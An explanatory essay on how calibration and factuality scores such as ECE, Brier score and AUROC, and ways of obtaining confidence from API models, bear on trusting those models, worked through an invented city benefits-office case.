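# Calibration and factuality scores as evidence for trusting language models served through an API

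## Models reached through an API, and what a score is used to show

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing to produce its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and look inside it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive replies. An API model is one that outsiders can use only through an API. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs*, count GPT, Claude and Gemini among such models and call them black boxes because customers can observe only their inputs and outputs.

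A customer who uses a model through an API has to judge it by its answers, or by scores that others have calculated from them. Suppliers and researchers offer two kinds of score as reasons to trust a model. Calibration scores measure how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and factuality scores measure how much of what it states is true. How strongly a good score of either kind supports relying on the model depends partly on what the API lets anyone see.

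### What a request sends and what comes back

A request names a model and contains a prompt, the text the model should answer. It usually also contains a system prompt with standing instructions from the business that built the service, such as "answer only questions about parking permits". The person typing the question may never see these instructions, but they outrank the question. Under the rules in OpenAI's developer reference page *Create a model response*, system and developer messages take precedence over the user's.

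The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Raschka (2026), in a set of slides on text generation, uses the phrase "The capital of Germany is" as an example. The phrase becomes five numbers, and the model returns a sixth, which stands for "Berlin". The software appends it and runs the model again for the next token. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software draws one at random in proportion to them. In ten thousand draws, "Berlin" would come up most of the time, but not necessarily every time.

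The same question can get different answers, even within the same minute. Often this is harmless. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey", where a random number determines which word is used. The same process applies when the candidates are two different income limits for a benefit, and the random number then determines which limit the user is given.

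A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likelier words. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. At T = 1 nothing changes, and at T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. As T approaches 0, the software picks the likelier word practically every time, though Anthropic warned in its 2025 API reference that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0.

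Customers are losing control over sampling settings, such as temperature, on many newer models. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets a temperature other than the default. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. An unofficial table, compiled by a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings. An evaluator who ran a test at temperature 0 on an older model may therefore be unable to repeat it under the same conditions on the model's successor.

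Some APIs also return token probabilities. On request, OpenAI can return the logprob of each token in a reply, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token, along with the logprobs of alternative tokens. A logprob of −0.105 corresponds to a probability of 0.90. Other providers offer less. The request format in Anthropic's *Create a Message Batch*, in the API version of October 2026, has seventeen fields for each message, but none for requesting token probabilities or setting a temperature.

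Many current models also write long reasoning before the visible answer, which the customer pays for but cannot read. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. In one sample bill on that page, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, leaving 162 for the customer to read. OpenAI and Anthropic both supply a summary on request. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a different model writes Anthropic's summaries, no setting returns the raw reasoning, and newer models return no reasoning text by default. On some of these newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, customers also cannot turn the reasoning off.

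### What stays out of sight

The provider keeps the model's weights on its servers, along with the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. API customers therefore cannot record activations and look for patterns that accompany wrong answers, as researchers can with an open model. They also cannot search the training data, so nobody outside the company can readily check whether it already included a test's questions and answers.

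The customer gets a model that has been through at least two rounds of training. The first, on raw text, produces a model that predicts the next token. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and give answers that human or automated raters score highly, which also changes the probabilities it assigns to its answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews earlier findings, including evidence that post-training can damage calibration while improving accuracy. A customer with access only to the post-trained model cannot compare it with the earlier version.

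Changes to a model already in service are harder still to see, though providers announce some of them. In the 3 November 2026 entry of its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic announced that text from three existing models, Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark, a pattern in the choice of words that someone with the right key can detect. The watermark replaces the ordinary random number at the sampling step with one derived from the key and the preceding words. Anthropic found no effect on content or readability in its internal testing, and there is no particular reason to doubt that. Still, the models' names stayed the same, and customers know about the change because Anthropic told them. They could notice an unannounced update only as a shift in the answers, which is easy to mistake for chance because sampling is random. Model names are of limited help. OpenAI,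 for example, has listed dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 alongside the plain gpt-4o, which does not by itself identify a version.

### Accuracy, calibration and factuality

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence. Factuality is the extent to which the statements in its answers are true or supported by a reference source.

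A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right. It would still be perfectly calibrated if both figures were 30%, but most of its answers would be wrong and its confidence scores wouldn't show which ones. People worry more about models whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. Xie and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 95% confidence to a wrong diagnosis of a rare disease when about 40% would have been appropriate, given its limited knowledge of the field.

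### An invented case

In this invented example, a city's benefits office wants a model to answer residents' questions about help with rent: who qualifies, which documents to bring, and what happens to a payment when someone in the household finds work. A supplier proposes an API model and shows the office a slide that reads "92% factual, calibration error 4%".

Taken at face value, the first figure means that 92 of every 100 things that somebody checked turned out to be true. The slide leaves open whether those things were whole answers or single claims cut out of answers. The second figure means that the model's confidence and its rate of correct answers lay, on average, four percentage points apart. A buyer would not often see that second figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense went through the public reports for recent releases in nine model families, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet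 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of test results but no calibration score in any of them. (They offer the review as an illustration, not a complete count, and name OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report as an exception.)

The office plans to send any reply with a confidence of 95% or more straight to the resident and have a caseworker read the others first. The managers have decided that they can tolerate an error in one in twenty of the replies that no caseworker reads. When they say "We can rely on it", they mean that the model will meet this standard in daily use and will not cause other kinds of trouble.

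To get from the slide to that conclusion, the office needs five premises.

1. The score measures what its name says. "92% factual" has to reflect how much was true, and not merely how much got past whoever or whatever did the checking. The 4% has to be a fair summary of how far confidence strays from correctness.
2. The model served is the model tested. The office will send its requests to a name on a price list, with its own system prompt and whatever settings the API allows, perhaps months after the test.
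3. The result holds for questions unlike the test's. The test may have asked for the birthplaces of scientists. Residents will ask whether a lodger's rent counts as income.
4. Better-scoring models also fail less in other ways. The office cares about mistakes that neither figure counts, such as a reply that ignores the system prompt, or two different answers to the same question in different words.
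5. Whoever relies on the answer receives the confidence that was measured. If the supplier worked out the 4% from token probabilities, then those probabilities have to reach the software that sorts the replies. A resident who sees only a fluent paragraph has received something else.

The full conclusion requires all five premises to be true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, all five would be true only 59% of the time. This calculation is too crude to use as an estimate, since the premises are surely not independent and each can hold in part, but it shows how individually plausible premises can lead to a conclusion that is only slightly more likely to be true than false. A more modest conclusion would require less. For example, if a caseworker read every reply before it went out, the office could do without the confidence figure, and the fifth premise would matter far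 less to residents.

### Evidence short of proof

No score can prove that a model will behave reliably, because any test covers a finite set of questions and the next resident may ask something outside it. A score can still make reliability more probable, by an amount that depends on how often an unreliable model would earn the same score.

Suppose the office starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model meets its standard. Suppose also that nine in ten models that meet the standard would produce a slide as good as this one, and that six in ten of those that fall short would too. Then the slide raises the probability only from 50% to 60%. If only two in ten of the inadequate models could produce such a slide, the probability would rise to 82%. These numbers are made up, but in general a good score is weaker evidence the more often unsuitable models get one, and each way that one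 of the five premises can fail is a way for an unsuitable model to get a good score.

The office can also treat the score as a prediction and test it on its own questions. It has to write the prediction down before the answers come in and make it definite enough to fail. For example, it could predict that about 20 at most of the next 400 replies with a confidence of 95% or more will contain an error, as judged by a caseworker who knows the rules but not the model's confidence. If the true error rate were one in twenty, chance variation would put most batches of 400 between 11 and 29 errors, so a count of 24 would be inconclusive, while a count of 60 would show that the prediction was wrong.

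A low error count would still not be enough to show that the score was useful, because the office might have predicted the count just as well without it. To check, the office could put the same questions to a second model with a clearly worse score. If the second model makes many more errors, the score gave the office useful information. If both make a dozen, the questions were probably easy.

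## Calibration and the numbers that measure it

A figure like the "calibration error 4%" on the supplier's slide comes from a list of answers that records the model's confidence in each answer and whether it was right. Getting a confidence figure from an API model takes some extra work, so for now we assume that every answer comes with one.

A model is calibrated if P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value of p that it uses. In other words, a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. The definition only makes sense for groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that a confidence of, say, 70% was a poor estimate.

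Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, about events that happened after the models' training. All five were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 0.120. GPT-5.2 in its XHigh setting had comparable accuracy but a calibration error of 0.395.

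Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) calls this failure prediction and measures it separately from calibration, because a model can have either without the other.

### Three models and a hundred questions

Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions about benefits, and each gets 70 right. Model A gives every answer 90% confidence, and Model B gives every answer 70%. Model C gives 95% confidence to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 40% confidence to the other 40, of which 13 are right.

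Evaluators usually plot such results in a reliability diagram. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and plot one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Model A has a single point, 20 percentage points below the diagonal, and Model B has a single point on it. Model C has one point on the diagonal, at 95%, and another slightly below it, at 40% confidence and 32.5% accuracy.

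Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, accₖ is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and confₖ is the bin's average confidence. Model A scores 0.20 and model B scores 0. Model C's confidence is off by 0.075 on 40% of its answers, so it scores 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.03.

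Root-mean-square calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − confₖ)² )

Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, a 2020 paper on image classifiers, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues preferred the squared version because extremely miscalibrated predictions tend to do more harm. On this measure A scores 0.20, B scores 0 and C about 0.05.

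B scores best on both measures, but its confidence doesn't help the benefits office decide which replies a caseworker should check. If replies need 95% confidence to skip the caseworker, caseworkers read all 100. If the threshold is 70%, residents receive all 100 directly, and 30 are wrong. With model C and a 95% threshold, residents receive 60 replies directly and three are wrong, which is the one-in-twenty error rate the managers said they could tolerate.

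AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

Each model has 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For A and B, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. For C, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,539 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 39, and 522 are ties, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. If C's confidence levels were 60% and 10% instead of 95% and 40%, its AUROC would be the same, but no reply would pass the office's 95% rule.

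The measure closest to the office's decision is accuracy at a chosen coverage, as the share of questions answered is often called. The evaluator ranks answers by confidence, keeps the top share and counts how many of those are right. At 60% coverage, C's accuracy is 95%. At 80% it falls to about 79%, because half of the 40%-confidence answers must be included and nothing shows which half is better. A and B stay at about 70% at any coverage.

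### The Brier score, and why it rewards honest confidence

The Brier score skips the bins and compares each confidence directly with the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)² over all answers, where pᵢ is the model's confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Model A, with a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, scores 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, for an average of 0.25. Model B averages 0.21 and model C about 0.12.

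| Model | Confidence given | ECE | RMS error | Brier | AUROC | Accuracy at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 70% |
| B | 70% on all | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 70% |
| C | 95% on 60, 40% on 40 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 95% |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model minimizes its expected score by reporting the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is q and the model reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero only when p equals q.

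ECE gives no such guarantee. If model C gave every answer 70% confidence, as model B does, its ECE would improve from 0.03 to 0, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.12 to 0.21. A developer who trained or selected models on ECE alone would therefore have a small reason to prefer B to C.

An old result from weather forecasting explains how the Brier score takes in both properties. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use it to split the score into three parts:

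Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over the bins, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far accuracy within the bins departs from overall accuracy, which is large when confidence sorts answers well. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three invented models. A adds 0.04 for its miscalibration and earns no resolution. C adds only 0.002 and earns 0.094. (The split is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence, as they do here, and approximate otherwise.)

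Ghosh and his co-authors found the same pattern in real models. They tested small open models from the Qwen2.5 family on factual and mathematical questions, and compared stated confidence with sampling agreement. For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea"; sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers that match. On the 842 questions where every signal was available, stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, but sampling agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The models got only 28% of these questions right, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and test, stated confidence, once calibrated, never rose above 50%, staying close to the average much as model B does. These models are weak compared with those companies now sell through APIs, so the sizes of the differences may not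 carry over. The ranking can still reverse in stronger models, because the reversal depends only on how the scores are calculated.

The uncertainty term also makes it risky to compare Brier scores across tests. A model that gets 5% of the questions right and gives every answer 5% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than C, but is nearly useless. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) describes a case in Chinese where a model had almost lost the ability to do the task, and the Brier score rewarded uniformly low confidence in its mostly wrong answers. It advises drawing no conclusions from calibration measures where accuracy is at or below chance. Reporting what a constant forecast would have scored on the same questions (0.21 in the invented example) guards against milder versions of this problem.

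### One reply, or the question as a whole

A model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so its confidence can mean two things. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration, in which confidence should match the correctness of one particular reply, from capability calibration, in which it should match the model's expected success rate on the question.

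Suppose the office asks whether a lodger's rent counts as income, and the model would answer correctly in 60 out of 100 attempts. A confidence of 60% exactly matches the model's accuracy on the question, but it is little help in judging a single reply, because the 60 correct replies and the 40 incorrect ones all carry the same figure. Ideally, a correct reply would have a confidence near 100% and an incorrect one near 0%.

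Each meaning has its own Brier score. The response version compares confidence with 1 or 0, as above. The capability version compares it with the success rate μ:

Capability Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − μᵢ)²

With a confidence of 60% on the lodger question, the capability score is 0 and the response score averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Yang and his co-authors prove that, whatever the confidence, the two scores differ by the variance of correctness, which is μ(1 − μ) for each question and 0.24 here. Using the response score to judge a forecast about the question therefore penalises the forecast for randomness it described correctly.

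Measuring capability calibration takes more sampling, because the evaluator has to estimate the model's success rate on each question. Yang's team sampled 100 replies per question, which still leaves a standard error of about five percentage points on a true rate of 60%. They then compared ways of predicting the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. For 64 attempts by the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems, the mean squared error was 0.080 when the prediction used certain knowledge of whether one reply was right, and 0.0002 when it used the measured success rate. The second result is close to true by definition, since the success rate nearly determines the answer. The first is more informative because it shows that even perfect knowledge about one reply is a poor guide to what the model can do on a question.

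Models differ in how well they predict their own success on a question. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-20b how likely it was to solve each question, its estimates were better than random numbers on all seven tests. Qwen3-8B's estimates were worse than random numbers on three of the seven.

The resident receives one reply, so the office mainly needs response calibration. It would need capability calibration if it wanted to decide, before querying the model, which questions should go directly to a caseworker or which ones justify paying for several attempts. A slide with only "calibration error 4%" on it doesn't show which of the two the supplier measured.

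### What can go wrong with the figures

The ECE depends on the number of bins. Suppose a model gives 92% confidence to 50 answers and gets all of them right, and gives 100% to another 50 and gets 46 right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall into the bin from 90% to 100%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 96%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins, confidence and accuracy differ by eight points in each, and the ECE is 0.08.

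The choice of bins can change the ECE in practice too. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) calculated the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, in several ways from the same answers. Ten bins of equal width gave 0.082 and twenty gave 0.102. Ten bins with equal numbers of answers gave 0.051, half the highest figure. The choice matters less in some other data. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, the ECE of a Llama 3 model in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with 10 to 25 bins. Most of the gaps between confidence and accuracy were probably large and in the same direction, so merging neighbouring bins cancelled little.

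Small samples inflate ECE. In a bin of 20 answers with 70% confidence, 14 should be right, but 12 or 16 would not be unusual, and either would count as a ten-point gap. Because ECE takes absolute values, chance deviations in opposite directions add up across bins instead of cancelling, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with 200 answers and 15 bins, and the usual calculation systematically reported a large calibration error. *V-ECE* (2026) traces the problem to using the same answers both to estimate each bin's accuracy and to measure how far confidence is from that estimate. It proposes measuring the gap on held-out answers, where a poor accuracy estimate can only lower the result.

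In another simulation by Roelofs's group, samples of fewer than 500 answers reliably revealed miscalibration only when it was above 10%, and detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. These figures are a rough guide, because the exact thresholds depend on how a model spreads its confidence and the group worked with image classifiers. The gap between 0.120 and 0.395 on the 300 Kalshi questions is too large to be an accident of sampling. But if a supplier reports a calibration error of 4% from 300 questions, the model's true error could easily be zero or noticeably more than 4%. Using bins with equal numbers of answers reduces the bias. So does a method that Roelofs and her colleagues introduced, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises with confidence from bin to bin. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026)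 uses that method for all its language-model results.

When language models state their confidence as a number, they mostly use a few round ones, a complication that image classifiers mostly lack. Dai and Wang asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on three tests. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Most bins are then almost empty, and the ECE mainly reflects the gap between confidence and accuracy at one or two values.

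Bunching also limits what the office can do with a threshold. GPT-5.2's most common confidence value was 95, which it gave on 42% of the questions, and it was right 85% of the time when it did. If the benefits questions turned out the same way, 15% of the replies at that value would be wrong, three times what the office tolerates. Raising the threshold to 96% would exclude all of these replies, and no threshold would keep only the more accurate ones.

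ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Model A, with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, has the same ECE as a model with 50% confidence and 70% accuracy. Model A's overconfidence lets wrong answers reach residents, while the other model's underconfidence makes caseworkers review correct replies unnecessarily. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence distinguishes the two, giving +0.20 for Model A and −0.20 for the other.

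The location of the error can matter just as much. A model D could give the same confidence figures as C, 95% on 60 questions and 40% on 40, but get 54 and 16 of them right. Like C, it would have 70 right answers in total and an ECE of 0.03. Its RMS calibration error would be slightly lower than C's, 0.04 against 0.05. But D's error is in the high-confidence group, so the office would send out six wrong replies with D and only three with C. The office cannot tell from an average over all answers whether the model is calibrated at the threshold it plans to use.

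Finally, almost any confident model can look well calibrated on an easy test. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence produces a misleadingly low ECE when accuracy is high. A model that is right 96% of the time and assigns 99% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 3%, better than the supplier's 4%, but its confidence scores can't help users identify which answers are wrong.

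### What a usable report would include

A buyer who wants to use confidence for sorting replies could reasonably ask a supplier for the following.

- The number of questions, the accuracy, and what the confidence refers to: one reply or the question, and how the evaluator obtained it.
- The number of replies that came without a usable confidence figure. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), for example, calculates accuracy over all replies but the confidence measures only over those with a valid figure. That is a sensible rule as long as the reader knows how many replies dropped out, since they may well be the difficult ones.
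- The ECE with the number and type of bins, and the signed difference between confidence and accuracy next to it.
- The Brier score, with the score of a constant forecast for comparison, and the AUROC.
- Accuracy at the threshold or coverage the buyer intends to use, with the number of answers behind it.
- An interval for each of these figures. Repeatedly resampling the test questions will usually provide one, and *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) develops a method specifically for the squared form of calibration error.

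Uncertainty intervals can change the conclusion drawn from a comparison of calibration scores. When Ghosh and colleagues pooled all their test data, the best and worst of their three confidence signals differed in ECE by 0.007, but the interval for that difference ran from −0.016 to +0.027, which includes zero. They had predicted a clear ranking and reported that the prediction had failed.

None of this requires new data. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, the standard measures need only a confidence score and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and most benchmarks in use already provide both. Long answers that are partly right are harder, because someone must first reduce each one to a single verdict. Stated confidence is even simpler to report. The models that Dai and Wang tested used at most 28 different values, so a supplier could print the entire result as a table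 with 28 rows or fewer, showing how many answers had each value and how many of those were right. For model C the table would have two rows, one showing 57 of 60 answers right at 95% and the other showing 13 of 40 right at 40%, and the office could calculate every figure in this comparison from them.

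## How a confidence figure is obtained from an API model

An API model's ordinary reply doesn't include a confidence figure, so anyone calculating a calibration score has to obtain one separately. They can read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, ask the model how sure it is, or send the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The "4%" on the supplier's slide could come from any of these methods, and the same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on which one is used.

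### Token probabilities

A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = Πₜ P(tokenₜ | question, earlier tokens)

Software that receives logprobs adds them up and takes the exponential of the sum to get a confidence figure. This is the cheapest method because the logprobs arrive with the original reply, so it needs no extra API requests.

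The product of the token probabilities shrinks with every additional token. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.95, a ten-token answer scores 0.60 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.36, purely because of the difference in length. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tests two remedies on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Length normalisation takes the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens, which gives 0.95 for both answers. The other remedy uses only the probabilities of the tokens that carry the result, such as "35" in "Answer: 35".

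Length normalisation can hide a low probability on the token that matters most. Suppose a reply about the monthly income limit has ten tokens, and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to nine of them but 0.40 to the one that states the amount. The normalised probability of the reply is still 0.90.

The plain product can fail badly, as it did with GPT-3. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the ECE of the plain product equalled the model's accuracy to within 0.03 percentage points on four of five tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ECE was 52.30% and the accuracy 52.31%. The two match when the confidence in practically every answer is zero, as it will be for a long enough text. The key token had the highest AUROC on four of the five tests, but only between 0.53 and 0.67. On questions about dates it scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

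Neither remedy accounts for different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a resident asks whether a lodger's rent counts as income. The model gives a probability of 0.30 to "Yes, it counts", 0.25 to "It counts as income", 0.15 to "Yes, you must declare it" and 0.30 to "No". The total for yes is 70%, but the most likely wording of yes has the same probability as "No". The opposite mistake is also possible, because a high probability may only mean that each word is likely to follow the ones before it, as in Xiong and colleagues' example, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

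Multiple-choice questions avoid the problems of length and wording, since the answer is a single letter. The best-known result of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A to D with its accuracy on part of MMLU. Before post-training, the model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but calibration was significantly worse afterwards. The two versions were about equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested, so the worse calibration was probably mostly due to changes in the model's confidence rather than in its answers.

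In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) suggest why post-training can damage a model's calibration. If the raw training text answers a question one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, a model that learns to predict the text does best by giving the more common answer a probability of 70%. If raters then prefer that answer, training for high ratings pushes its probability towards 100%, regardless of how likely it is to be true. Tian and colleagues found this kind of damage in an open model, Llama-2-70B, by comparing versions from before and after post-training.

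The type of post-training appears to matter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, another open model. The original version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which had also been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The first two were trained with a proper scoring rule, which, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities, but the preference training used no such rule.

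The same token probability can correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to medical licensing questions to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, its predecessor, answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time. A rule that accepts every answer with a probability of 95% or more would have let through about 7 errors per hundred accepted answers with GPT-4 and 45 with GPT-3.5.

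Recalibration can repair some of this. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a post-trained model's confidence using a small open model that has only been pre-trained, without needing questions with known answers. Using Gemma-3-12B as the small model, the method cut the ECE of GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%, which is still higher than the 4% on the supplier's slide.

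All of this depends on the provider returning token probabilities, which OpenAI does on request and Anthropic does not. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) noted in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* that OpenAI had only recently made token probabilities available, and warned that providers might withdraw them for security reasons.

Hidden reasoning causes a further difficulty. If r stands for one possible line of reasoning, the probability of an answer is

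P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Logprobs for the visible answer cover only the last factor, and only for the line of reasoning the model happened to produce. Suppose the model's reasoning arrives at an income limit of $1,900 in six attempts out of ten and $2,100 in the other four. Once the reasoning has settled on an amount, the model writes that amount with a probability of 0.99. The office would see 0.99 for either answer, because the figure measures how reliably the model writes down the amount it has reached, not how often it reaches that amount.

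### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a model to state its confidence works with any API, because it only requires an extra instruction in the request. In the simplest version, the evaluator asks for an answer and the probability that it is correct. In another, the evaluator asks for several guesses with a probability for each, and keeps the guess with the highest probability. A third version replaces the numbers with a list of phrases, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". Stating confidence adds a few tokens to each reply, or requires a second request if the evaluator asks about confidence separately.

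Tian and colleagues tested these prompts on five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the post-trained Llama-2-70B. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. For comparison, they also asked each question ten times without mentioning confidence and took the share of replies that gave the most common answer as the confidence figure. Their ECE figures for three of the models follow.

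| Model and test | Share of ten replies | One guess with a probability | Four guesses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2, TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
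| Claude 2, SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2, TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |

Stated confidence usually had the lower error, although Claude 1 was worse calibrated on SciQ and TruthfulQA when it stated a probability for one guess than when the researchers counted its replies. Asking for four guesses helped most on the science questions. Tian and colleagues link the benefit of several guesses to a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong.

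The gain was also mostly in calibration. On SciQ, asking GPT-4 for four guesses cut the ECE from 0.219 to 0.056, but the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage went from 0.820 to 0.815. The confidence figures became more realistic but were no more useful for picking out wrong answers.

Phrases such as "likely" must be converted into numbers before anyone can score them. Tian and colleagues first used a survey in which 123 people had said what probability they attached to each phrase. With those numbers, GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.148. They then replaced the survey numbers with the model's actual accuracy when it used each phrase, measured on other questions from the same test, and the ECE fell to 0.028. The benefits office could do the same by having caseworkers check a few hundred replies marked "likely". If 82% are right, the office can treat "likely" as 82% for this model on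 these questions, even if residents understand the word differently.

Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results when they asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open models, Vicuna and LLaMA 2, to answer questions from eight tests and give a confidence figure for each answer. The tests covered subjects including arithmetic, dates, law and business ethics. Most of the confidence figures were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The average ECE was 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had the best average AUROC of the five models, at only 0.627.

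The two papers largely answer different questions about stated confidence, though they seem to disagree about whether it is any good. Tian and colleagues find that it is usually better than an alternative, while Xiong and colleagues find that it falls short of what a user would need. The tests differ too, since Tian's group used short factual questions and left open whether the results would hold for reasoning, which makes up much of Xiong's set. The two papers' ECE figures may also be on different scales, because Tian's group describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error.

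More confusingly, the two groups mean different things by the model's own probabilities. Tian's group estimated them by counting how often the model gave each reply, because many providers did not return token probabilities, but their paper calls the estimates conditional probabilities and the caption of its first figure calls them log probabilities. Xiong's group used actual token probabilities from GPT-3 and found them slightly better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522. Stated confidence can therefore do better than the model's probabilities in one paper and worse in the other without contradiction, because the papers measured different quantities.

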